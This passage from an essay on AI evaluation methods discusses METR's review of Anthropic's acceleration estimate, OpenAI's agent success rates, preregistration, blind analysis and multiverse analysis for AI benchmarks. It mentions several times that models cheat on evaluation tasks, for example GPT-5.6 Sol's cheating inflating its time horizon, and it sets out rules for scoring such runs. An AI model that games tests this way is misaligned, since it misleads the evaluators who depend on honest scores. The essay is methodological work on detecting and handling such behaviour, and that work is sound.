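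Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reasons may be good, but they don't help a reader judge whether the acceleration has independent support. It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might attract investors but also bring the company closer to the thresholds in its own safety policy.

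Anthropic's earlier public statements suggested less acceleration than its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true factor might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A measurement this uncertain cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public statement was firmer than the evidence justified. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

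On the whole, METR apparently did not find what it had expected. The newsletter thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. One METR researcher, Kwa, had argued earlier that AI was plausibly making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, but he noted that colleagues disagreed. The disagreements continued during the assessment, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's conclusion, like Terrace's about Nim, is more credible because it went against expectations, although it could still be wrong.

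METR was also consistent in distrusting self-reported productivity. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on a staff survey that supported a reassuring conclusion, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own productivity. In the autumn, informal polls at Anthropic pointed the other way. Users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR called these polls very weak evidence too. It had good grounds for distrusting both, because the developers in its own 2025 trial had thought they were 20% faster when they were slower.

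### Naam's evidence from OpenAI's work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that the best-known charts of AI progress mislead people because they rely on tasks that a program can score. Real research is messier, and he prefers data on how often AI agents succeed at the work researchers actually give them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the success rate of the company's agents working without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

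Naam estimates from this data that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. From similar data, he estimates about nine minutes for Google's agents. The task lengths he derives from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, even though this weakened his own case.

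Part of the gap comes from METR's use of newcomers' times, since a specialist may be up to ten times as fast, as Naam accepts. If OpenAI estimates how long its own specialists would take, this could reduce a 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold. With horizons doubling every four months, the gap would shrink from about 20 months of progress to about seven. Naam also makes the more serious claim that the gap is growing.

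Whether it is growing depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The calculation below uses task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours for OpenAI's two groups, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draws METR's curve through the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
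| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's chart. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, a doubling time of about 19 months. An optimist and a sceptic can therefore each find support in the same four percentages. The calculation is crude, especially for the 80% horizon, because it extends each curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. OpenAI's results on short tasks would be a better basis for the 80% figure. Even so, someone who reads only one of the last two rows will have a very incomplete idea of what happened.

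### How each side can dismiss the other

Someone who believes in rapid acceleration can treat OpenAI's data as the anomaly. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that this choice may have changed. As the models improved, researchers may have given them harder and vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. The data would then have the same fault as METR's second developer trial, where people's choice of tasks hid some of the benefit of AI.

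The warning can also support the sceptic. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring made up a fifth of their work in March and half in October, their overall success rate would rise from about 36% to 52% without any improvement in the models. A believer in acceleration who uses changing tasks to explain the slow growth at 80% has to doubt the fast growth at 50% for the same reason.

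Naam can in turn treat Anthropic's index as the anomaly. It measures tasks that are easy to verify, and METR concedes that the index may exaggerate the improvement. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that greater spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so more staff, more experiments or better data could still have contributed. These doubts are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if Naam also applied them to OpenAI's figures. OpenAI reports those figures about its own products, using its own estimates of success, and outsiders cannot inspect the underlying tasks either.

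*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure similar to Anthropic's index. Epoch's own estimate since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so the ratio is about 1.2, far below Anthropic's 1.9. The two companies may really differ, or the comparison periods may explain the gap. Anthropic's baseline starts in March 2024, before Epoch's index sped up, while OpenAI's figure is compared with a period when progress was already faster. The companies could settle this by recalculating both ratios with the same start date and the same rule for unreleased models.

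Independent tests of open-ended research would also help. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after trying them on poor data and stopped with more than half of their model-call budget unspent. This supports Naam's view that success on verifiable tasks does not carry over to messy ones. But there were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Newer agents might also do better, so repeating the test with each generation of models would make it more informative.

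OpenAI could best help settle the disagreement about its data by keeping a random sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March and giving them to later agents. Because the tasks would be the same, any rise in success would have to come from better models or a better harness. Anthropic could publish success rates by task length, as OpenAI does. As Anthropic releases the models that METR saw, outsiders can test whether their scores match those expected from a rate of 1.9, without the redacted evidence.

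The two sides could also commit to numerical predictions. If the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks keeps growing at its rate since March, it will be about 20 minutes by March 2027. If it starts doubling every five months, as the 50% horizon has been, it will be about 33 minutes. The difference is small enough for either side to explain away afterwards, so they would have to agree beforehand on which tasks to sample, what counts as success and how to adjust for impossible tasks.

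## Preregistering an AI evaluation

An evaluator who has no opponent to agree terms with can still commit herself in advance by preregistering her test. She posts her plan with a time stamp before she knows the results, usually on a public site such as the Open Science Framework, so that readers can compare what she planned with what she did. Medical researchers had long been registering their trials when psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s, after learning how easily an honest researcher can produce a false finding.

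### How flexible analysis produces false findings

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments in which the treatment did nothing, so a standard test should have found an effect only 5% of the time. They let an imaginary researcher make four ordinary choices after seeing the data: which of two related outcomes to report, whether to add more participants, whether to take participants' sex into account, and whether to leave out one of three conditions. Each choice alone raised the rate of false findings to between about 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

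They also ran a real experiment on students and analysed it in this flexible way. It seemed to show that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made the students almost a year and a half younger.

Experiments on AI give researchers even more choices, and each extra attempt costs very little. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates towards it, as it does with people. The study combined nine models with different system prompts, questions, numbers, ways of presenting the number and rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On the scale used, zero means no pull and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could choose versions that showed a human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias. Some of this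 variation presumably reflects real differences between the models, but readers can't tell how much if a paper reports only a few of the versions.

Vaccaro is writing about experiments on how AI agents behave, and she thinks ordinary benchmarks leave less room for this because their questions and scoring are fixed. That is true of a multiple-choice quiz but much less true of a long software task, where the evaluator also chooses the harness, the token limit and the rules on cheating.

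### Registered Reports

A Registered Report prevents a journal from rejecting a study because its result is dull or unwelcome, which preregistration alone does not do. The researcher submits the question, methods and planned analysis, reviewers criticise them, and the journal accepts the paper before any results exist. It then publishes whatever the researcher finds, if she carried out the study properly. The reviewers judge the methods without seeing results, as one group did in Mahoney's experiment. They can also ask for a missing control condition while there is still time to add one.

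Few AI researchers use either method. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, held workshops for preregistered papers in 2020 and 2021, but these drew few submissions compared with the main conference.

Registered Reports would also be too slow for much AI evaluation. Peer review can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. They would better suit slower work, such as a new benchmark or a trial like METR's study of software developers.

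### What an evaluator should fix in advance

Vaccaro's template for preregistering experiments with AI agents starts with the exact version of the model and the date of access, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Researchers also record the full text of every prompt and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. They set limits on tokens, time and retries. If another model will grade the answers, they fix its version and instructions too. They then decide how to treat refusals and garbled answers, which outcome is the main one, and what result would support the hypothesis.

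The template also includes questions about the pilot tests: how many prompts the researchers tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have chosen the one that gave the result she expected, though trying that many is not necessarily wrong. Evaluators can run pilot tests on separate practice tasks, as METR does, and also disclose the testing history.

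Researchers who want to show that a finding holds across several models have to name all the models beforehand and report every one. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of showing the expected pattern by luck. If a researcher names three models in advance, the chance that all three show it is 12.5%. If she tests six and reports three that worked without disclosing the others, her paper would also show three successes out of three, but the chance of finding at least three to report is about 66%.

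An evaluator should also state in her plan which result would change her conclusion. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make this part of *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer that concludes its model is below a risk threshold must report what evidence would have put the model above it. For full credit, the developer must also report whether it had registered this interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party.

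In their sample preregistration, an imaginary developer tells the British and American government AI testing institutes that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. These include the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Registering with a third party is useful because publishing the full plan might reveal dangerous details. The developer can still change its interpretation later if it openly acknowledges the change.

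The standard covers only what developers report, not how well they test. A developer could get full credit under a literal reading by stating the conditions and admitting that it had registered nothing. That disclosure would still help, because readers could see whether the conditions were demanding.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. These were among the most detailed reports available, but all three did less well on some items, including detailed lists of the elicitation conditions. Without such a list, outsiders cannot check whether a developer followed its preregistered plan.

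*Evaluation Cards* also lists preregistration, but its online database does not collect evaluators' advance commitments. The paper leaves these to separate preregistration sites, out of concern that evaluators would not fill in forms about decisions that appear in no published document. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure in the database, evaluators' reports omit at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score.

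### A specimen plan

In the earlier example, an evaluator gave 200 questions to a new model, B, and its predecessor, A, expecting B to do better. She could have registered a plan like this before the first scored run:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Models | A and B, by exact version name, through their developer's own service, with dates of access |
| Questions | All 200; experts solve a random 40 afresh to check the answer key, without seeing any model's answers |
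| Prompt and sampling | One prompt, copied in full into the plan; the same temperature and reasoning setting for both models |
| Harness and budget | One named version of the harness; no web access; 16,000 tokens per attempt |
| Runs | Five attempts per question for each model, with no early stopping |
| Pilot history | Four prompts tried with both models on 20 practice questions; the prompt with the best average kept |
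| Crashes | Repeat an attempt only if the server log records an error; after three errors, drop the question for both models |
| Refusals | Count them as failures; also report scores without the questions that either model refused |
| Cheating | Run the same automatic check on every attempt; two people review all flagged attempts and 50 random unflagged passes per model; count cheating as failure and also report scores without those attempts |
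| Main measure | B's average score minus A's, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Conclusion | B is better on this test if the whole interval is above zero and worse if it is all below zero; otherwise the test does not settle the question |
| Conditional rule | If more than 5% of either model's attempts stop at the token limit, double the limit once for both models and report both sets of scores |
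| Changes | Date every amendment, state which results were known by then, and report the planned result too |

The evaluator may discover a weakness in the test while writing the plan. With the standard error of about 4.9 points from the earlier example, she would detect a true five-point improvement only about one time in six. Asking both models the same questions five times each should raise that chance, but she may still want to write more questions before she starts.

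Suppose B scores 41%, A scores 63%, and many of B's attempts stop at the token limit. The conditional rule applies, so the evaluator doubles the limit for both models. B rises to 58%, as it did before, and A rises to, say, 70%. The remaining 12-point gap is about two and a half standard errors, so she has to conclude that B is worse on this test. She can still try a new prompt, but she has to try it on both models and publish the 12-point deficit alongside the new results.

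The plan would not protect her from every error. If the answer key is wrong in a way that lowers B's score, and her 40 checked questions miss it, she will follow the plan and still run a misleading test. She also chose the 5% trigger herself, and an evaluator who expects B to need more tokens could set it low, although she has to set it before she knows which model it will help.

### A preregistered audit of AI evaluations

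For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) preregistered a study of published AI evaluations and disclosed where they had departed from their plan. They suspected that academic papers often test outdated models and draw conclusions about "AI" in general. They used an AI model to screen 112,303 records and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For about 12,700 of these, they could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model tested with the best one available at the time. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is about 8 points ahead of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

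Their plan named results that would count against their claims. For example, they expected few abstracts to state whether a model's reasoning mode was on, and would have given up this claim if at least half did, but only 2.2% did. Other thresholds were much less demanding. They estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, and their claim about this would have failed only if the share had been below 5%.

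They also predicted that papers with negative conclusions about AI would have tested models further behind the best available, but the data did not support this. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with an interval that included zero. The predicted result would have been convenient for anyone who thinks sceptical papers rely on old models. Without preregistration, the researchers could have left this test out without anyone knowing.

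Gringras and Salahshoor declare more than a dozen deviations, which vary widely in importance. They used a much cheaper AI model than planned to extract information from the papers, and checked its work against human coders and other models. They left two planned variables out of the test on negative conclusions and did not report the planned specification curve, which would have shown how the results changed across many combinations of analytical choices.

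One deviation from the plan made the study more informative, and a rule against unplanned analyses would have prevented it. The plan was to read only abstracts, but the study later included a search of the full text of the papers that could be obtained. In the full text, 21.2% of the relevant papers stated whether reasoning was on, almost ten times the share of abstracts that did. The full-text figure is fairer because researchers normally put settings in the methods section. It still supports the claim that most papers omit this information, but much less dramatically.

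Two other deviations are more worrying because they involve safeguards. The plan required the researchers to stop if a measure of agreement between two human coders on which model a paper had tested fell below 0.80. They initially got 0.896 and carried on, but they now report 0.681. The plan also required them to stop if three AI models agreed on fewer than 80% of cases. The models agreed on 79.2%, and the researchers did not stop. A shortfall of 0.8 percentage points may hardly matter, but a stopping rule is of little use if the researchers it applies to can decide to ignore it.

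The main figure also depends heavily on a registered assumption. Most papers do not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed in their plan that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 usable papers that do give a date, the median is 3.52. Those papers may be unusual, but this figure needs no guess about dates. The registration shows that they did not pick 180 days for the result it gave, but it does not show that 180 days is right.

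The researchers write that they committed to their tests before looking at the data, but they say only that the time stamp came before they posted the paper. Readers of any preregistered study should look for the stronger guarantee of a date before the researchers could have seen the results.

### Whether preregistration works

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large clinical trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register the main outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) did. One would expect this drop if researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the data. But the study only compares two periods, and ordinary care had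 also improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time, so much of this gap probably comes from selective analysis and publication. Some of it may come from the choice of topics, since many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies and researchers may choose this format for hypotheses they doubt.

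Neither comparison involved AI, where the distortion may be different. Medical researchers and psychologists usually want a positive result. An AI evaluator may want a high score or a low one, so counting positive results would not reveal whether preregistration made evaluations more accurate. A better test would be whether independent evaluators' scores for the same model agree more closely when the evaluators preregister their plans.

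Researchers also have to follow their plans or disclose any departures. *Comparing dream to reality* checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. Twenty-five departed from their plans, and only one of these disclosed every departure. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers (28%) either kept to the plan or disclosed all deviations. It also reports that undisclosed deviations in an earlier sample of psychology papers were most common in the analysis and the rules for excluding data, which are the parts of an AI evaluation where a late change can do the most harm.

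Departing from the plan is not in itself evidence of bias, and *Comparing dream to reality* points out that sticking to a bad plan would be poor statistical judgement. But a reader who sees the word "preregistered" will assume that the researchers did what they had planned. Even people who checked these studies against the plans found it hard to tell what the researchers had decided beforehand.

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko and colleagues, 2023) recommended preregistration. It reported that four laboratories had found 16 new effects using preregistration, large samples and open materials, and that 86% of the attempts to repeat them succeeded. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. One reason its editors gave was that the team had not preregistered the analyses behind the title's claim, although the paper said it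 had. The team had registered plans for individual experiments, but those plans did not cover the claim about the overall success rate. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by registering how she will score each model and then announcing an unregistered trend across all of them. She should state which conclusions her plan covers.

### Weak theories, cheap runs and plans that go wrong

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that preregistration cannot fix a weak theory. If a theory does not clearly imply a prediction, recording it in advance does not make the test any better. This applies to much of AI evaluation. Someone could preregister every detail of a coding test and then conclude that a model can replace software engineers, although nothing connects the score to that conclusion. A milder case is one of the hypotheses registered for *Frontier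 Lag*, that the median paper tests a model below the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor admit that this was almost bound to be true.

This is a good reason not to treat preregistration as a mark of quality, but a weaker reason to skip it. An evaluator who has to say what result would change her mind may realize that none would. The plan also lets others judge how risky the prediction was, as with the 5% threshold in *Frontier Lag*.

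A more practical objection is that AI experiments are too cheap and quick for preregistration to be useful. Vaccaro cites economists who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since a researcher could run it a hundred times and register only a version that works. Vaccaro replies that this makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages the search. She would have researchers disclose their pilot tests and attest that data collection has not begun. This will help honest researchers who might otherwise forget how much they tried, but it will not stop dishonest ones. Registering the plan before a model's release can give better protection, because an evaluator without early access cannot have tuned the plan to that model.

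That also helps with the complaint that models change faster than plans. An evaluator can register one standing plan, as METR in effect has a standard rule for scoring cheating, and add only each model's name and version on release day. A standing plan is also harder to adjust to suit a favourite model. It will go out of date as tasks become too easy or developers add new settings. The evaluator can then publish a dated amendment, preferably between releases, and run at least one older model under both versions to show how much the change matters.

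No plan can foresee everything a model will do. An evaluator bound to METR's standard rule, for instance, would have had to report 11.3 hours as the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, despite all the model's cheating. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues more generally that strict preregistration can lock researchers into a faulty analysis, and that a study can be statistically sound without a registered plan. It also warns that making new decisions during the analysis can invalidate the statistics if the researchers do not account for them.

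A conditional rule can cover some surprises even if the evaluator cannot predict their form. For example, she might decide beforehand that if reviewers confirm cheating in more than 10% of successful runs, she will publish the estimate under several scoring rules and call none of them the main result. For surprises that no rule covers, she can report the planned and amended results side by side and explain the change. The deviation hardly matters unless the two results lead to different conclusions, in which case readers know that the conclusion depends on a choice made late. She could also make that choice before she sees the scores, a method known as blind analysis.

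Sometimes the results are public before the evaluator writes her plan. A developer usually publishes benchmark scores on the day it releases a model, and anyone can download METR's past time horizons. An evaluator who registers a plan to fit a curve to those horizons may already know which curve gives the steepest trend, so the plan's time stamp would be very little evidence that she chose the curve without knowing the result. She should state what she has already seen, and she can register every defensible version of the analysis and report them all. Better still, she can register a forecast for models nobody has tested yet.

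For a new test of a released model, an evaluator can use fresh questions. Publishing them in the plan would let developers train on them, so she can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would change if she altered even one character. Gringras and Salahshoor did this for some of the prompts they used to extract data. When the evaluator releases the questions or shows them to an auditor, anyone with the file can recompute the hash and confirm that she did not replace inconvenient questions.

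## Blind analysis, full reporting and independent checks

In a blind analysis, somebody hides or alters part of the data so that an evaluator can look at it while making decisions without seeing how each decision affects the result. Particle physicists began doing this regularly around 1990. Stanford News (2015) reports that the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the Nobel-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter have urged researchers in other fields to do the same.

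### How physicists hide the answer

In 1932 Frank Dunnington published a measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation depended on an angle in his apparatus. Klein and Roodman recount in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* that he asked his machinist to make this angle close to 340 degrees, but not exactly 340, and did not learn its true value until he had finished the rest of the analysis. Until then, he could not tell whether a correction had brought his result closer to the value he expected.

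Modern experiments are usually too complicated for this, so physicists have a computer disguise the answer. The KTeV experiment measured a tiny difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. The physicists saw only this figure:

shown value = ± true value + *C*

The computer drew the offset *C* at random from a bell curve about four times as wide as the largest value theorists expected. It also chose the plus or minus sign at random, so the physicists could not tell which way a correction had moved the true value. They could still check their corrections and compare the data with simulations. They had to reveal the sign early to work out their margin of error, but they removed the offset only a week before announcing the result.

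Physicists looking for a rare event can hide the part of the data where it would appear. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory searched for kaons that decay into a muon and an electron. The physicists knew roughly where such a decay would appear in the data, so they hid every event in that region, called the signal box. They used the events outside it to choose their rules for rejecting background, then opened the box and found it empty.

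Blind analysis stops anyone from choosing a rule because it keeps or removes a particular event. Klein and Roodman calculate how little bias it takes to create a false discovery. Suppose physicists start with 2,500 background events and apply ten rules, each of which should keep 90% of them. About 870 should survive, give or take 30. If the physicists tune each rule to keep 1% more events than it should, about 90 extra events survive, which looks like a signal of three standard deviations.

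Before unblinding, the analysts freeze their rules, corrections and error estimates. A wider group of colleagues can then review the work and decide whether to reveal the result. If the analysts find a mistake afterwards, they may correct it, but they should state which changes they made after unblinding. Physicists at Irvine who tested the law of gravity improved their analysis after seeing the result, but also published the original blind measurement.

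Blinding can also make researchers miss something obvious. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who spent his time reducing background because an earlier experiment had indicated that the decay he was looking for was extremely rare. The decay was actually about a hundred times as common, and he could have seen it on the first day. Researchers can reduce this risk by looking at a small random sample of the data and keeping the rest hidden. In one search, the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO did this with 10% of its data, then left that 10% out of the final result.

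### Hiding models and scores from AI evaluators

Klein and Roodman point out that none of these methods works when people judge events one at a time by eye. AI evaluators do this when they look for cheating or broken tasks. A reviewer reading a transcript will often see whether the run succeeded, but the evaluator can still hide which model produced the transcript and how the verdict would affect that model's score.

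Hiding which group each sample belongs to can greatly change a result. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* describes a test in which one experimenter measured certain nerve-cell connections in healthy mice and in mice with a mutation that causes ALS. When the experimenter did not know which mice were which, they found no significant difference. When they measured the same slices, along with others, knowing which mice were which, the connections in the ALS mice came out about 20% smaller. The test involved only one experimenter, but that person did not know it was about blinding.

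Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that a blind analysis needs at least two parties: a data manager, who disguises the data, and an analyst, who decides how to analyse them. They could compare the new model B with its predecessor A as follows.

1. The data manager replaces the models' names with codes, deletes any mention of the names from the transcripts and keeps the scores to herself.
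2. Experts judge whether tasks are broken by reading the task, its tests and a few attempts from both models, without the scores.
3. Other reviewers read coded transcripts in random order and mark the ones that cheated. The manager mixes in some runs that she already knows to be honest or dishonest, to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.
4. The manager shuffles the labels on the results, so that on each question some of A's attempts count as B's and the reverse. The analyst uses this version to set the rules for crashes, refusals and outliers.
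5. The analyst freezes her rules and code and posts them with a time stamp. The manager then restores the real labels and they calculate the scores.

The shuffled version still shows the analyst how many runs crashed and how widely the scores vary. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) prefer shuffling to adding random noise for this reason in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*. But an analyst who already knows that A scored 63% can work out from a shuffled average of 52% that B scored 41%. The manager can prevent this by mixing in an undisclosed number of runs from a third model.

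Evaluators could protect a time horizon estimate from confirmation bias by dividing the work between two groups. The physicists who measured the muon's magnetism at Brookhaven had each group measure one of the two quantities they needed, and combined the results only at the end. A time horizon also depends on two things, which tasks the model passes and how long each task takes people. If one group finalizes the model's results without seeing the human times, and the other finalizes the human times without seeing the model's results, neither can easily steer the estimate towards the value it expects.

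The biggest weakness of a blind review is that a transcript may reveal the model. Models have recognisable habits of phrasing and tool use, and if the manager rewrote the transcripts in a neutral style, she might remove evidence of cheating. She can check how well the blind worked by asking reviewers to guess the model. With 100 transcripts from two models, they should get about 50 right by chance, with a standard deviation of 5, so 80 right guesses would mean the blind had largely failed.

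Medical researchers similarly ask patients which treatment they think they received. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* stresses that blinding succeeds by degrees, so a single cutoff for success is not very informative. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* adds that the usual measures can change a lot when only a few people answer differently. An AI evaluator can also check whether the guesses affected the verdicts. If reviewers excused more of A's suspicious runs when they thought the runs were B's, they probably favoured B.

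### Blinding compared with preregistration

The Many-Analysts Religion Project experimentally compared preregistration with blind analysis. Its organisers asked 120 research teams whether religious people report higher well-being, and gave them all the same data on 10,535 people in 24 countries. Sixty-one teams preregistered their analysis, and the other 59 planned it on a blinded version of the data.

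*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023) found that blinded teams departed from their plans less often than preregistered teams. The Bayes factor was 71, meaning the data were 71 times as probable if blinding reduces departures as under the alternative. An earlier summary by the researchers, Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, gave a Bayes factor of 11, which is still strong evidence. It estimated that teams had a 20% chance of departing from their plans with blinding and a 38% chance with preregistration. Eleven teams changed their data exclusion rules, and ten of those had preregistered. The researchers had expected blinding to save time, but both methods took about equally long.

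The blinded teams could see oddities in the data before they committed to their plans so, as expected, they had fewer reasons to change them later. This is an advantage for AI evaluation too, but the experiment could not test whether blinding made the answers more accurate, because nobody knew the true answer.

Researchers can combine preregistration with blind analysis. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, an analyst found an inconsistency in the preregistered plan and had to change it. He was still working on blinded data, so he could not have chosen the change to suit the result.

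Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen suggest letting opponents examine the blinded data too. When they repeated other psychologists' experiments, the original researchers raised many of their objections to the data and code only after seeing the results. Some of the objections identified real errors, but by then both sides knew whether the original finding had been replicated. An AI evaluator could likewise show a developer the settings, the code and the shuffled results before either of them knows the score. A complaint about the token limit would be more credible at that stage than after a bad score. However, the developer has usually run its own tests and may already have a good idea of how its model will do.

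### Running every defensible analysis

Even a blind analyst usually chooses one of many analyses she could have defended. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) showed how much that choice can matter by giving 29 teams the same data on football players and asking whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from slightly lower than for lighter-skinned players to almost three times as high.

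Analysts do not always disagree this much. In the religion project, all 99 teams with comparable estimates found that religious people reported higher well-being, although hardly any two teams got exactly the same figures. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* argues that the 29 teams should have worked blind, because people may want a particular answer to such a controversial question. Organisers can be biased too. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* recommends that they preregister how they will combine and report the teams' results.

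A single evaluator can do something similar with a multiverse analysis, in which she runs every defensible version of the analysis and reports all the results. Suppose she has three rules for cheating runs and two curves, and can either keep or drop tasks that are already public. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 estimates of a model's 50% time horizon, shown here in hours with invented figures.

| Cheating runs | All tasks, own slope | All tasks, shared slope | Private tasks, own slope | Private tasks, shared slope |
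|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Discard | 24 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Count as successes | 60 | 32 | 28 | 18 |

A specification curve plots these estimates in order of size, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. Here the estimates would run 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 13, 15, 18, 24, 28, 32 and 60 hours. Suppose the previous model's horizon is at most 4 hours under every version, and the trend predicted 16 hours for the new one. All twelve estimates support the claim that the new model is better, but only the five above 16 hours support the claim that it has kept up with the trend.

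In the grid, counting cheating runs as successes instead of failures has the largest effect, multiplying the horizon by about 4.6 on average. Keeping the public tasks multiplies it by 1.7, and changing the curve multiplies it by 1.5. The evaluator should therefore focus on closing loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, and worry less about the curve. METR's study of Claude Opus 4.6 mostly changed one or two assumptions at a time, whereas a full grid can also show how choices combine. For example, dropping the public tasks lowers the 7-hour estimate by only two hours but the 60-hour estimate by 32.

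A grid can mislead, however, because it may give poor analyses the same weight as good ones. The five estimates above 16 hours do not mean there is a 5 in 12 chance that the model is on trend. If the evaluator added a second version of counting cheating as success, and it gave the same results as the first, nine of 16 estimates would be above 16 hours, though nobody would have learned anything new about the model.

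She can answer this objection by leaving out analyses with known faults instead of treating the grid as a vote. For example, METR found that a shared slope predicted unseen results better, so she can leave out analyses without one. And if the question is what the model can do honestly, counting cheating as success is plainly wrong. The remaining estimates are 5, 7, 9 and 15 hours, all below the trend. But an optimist who drops the private-only estimates and those that treat cheating as failure is left with 15, 24, 32 and 60 hours. Since people can be biased in what they leave out, the evaluator should choose which analyses to exclude before she sees the estimates. She should also publish the full grid so that readers can make their own selection.

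### Auditing passes as well as failures

An evaluator can avoid one-sided checking with fairly little work by auditing a random sample of both passes and failures. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks. She checks 50 passes and finds two that should have failed, then checks 50 failures and finds ten that should have passed. At these rates, there are about 16 false passes and 20 false failures in the full set, so the corrected score is 404, or 80.8%, close to the original 80%. If she had checked only the failures, she would have raised the score to 84%.

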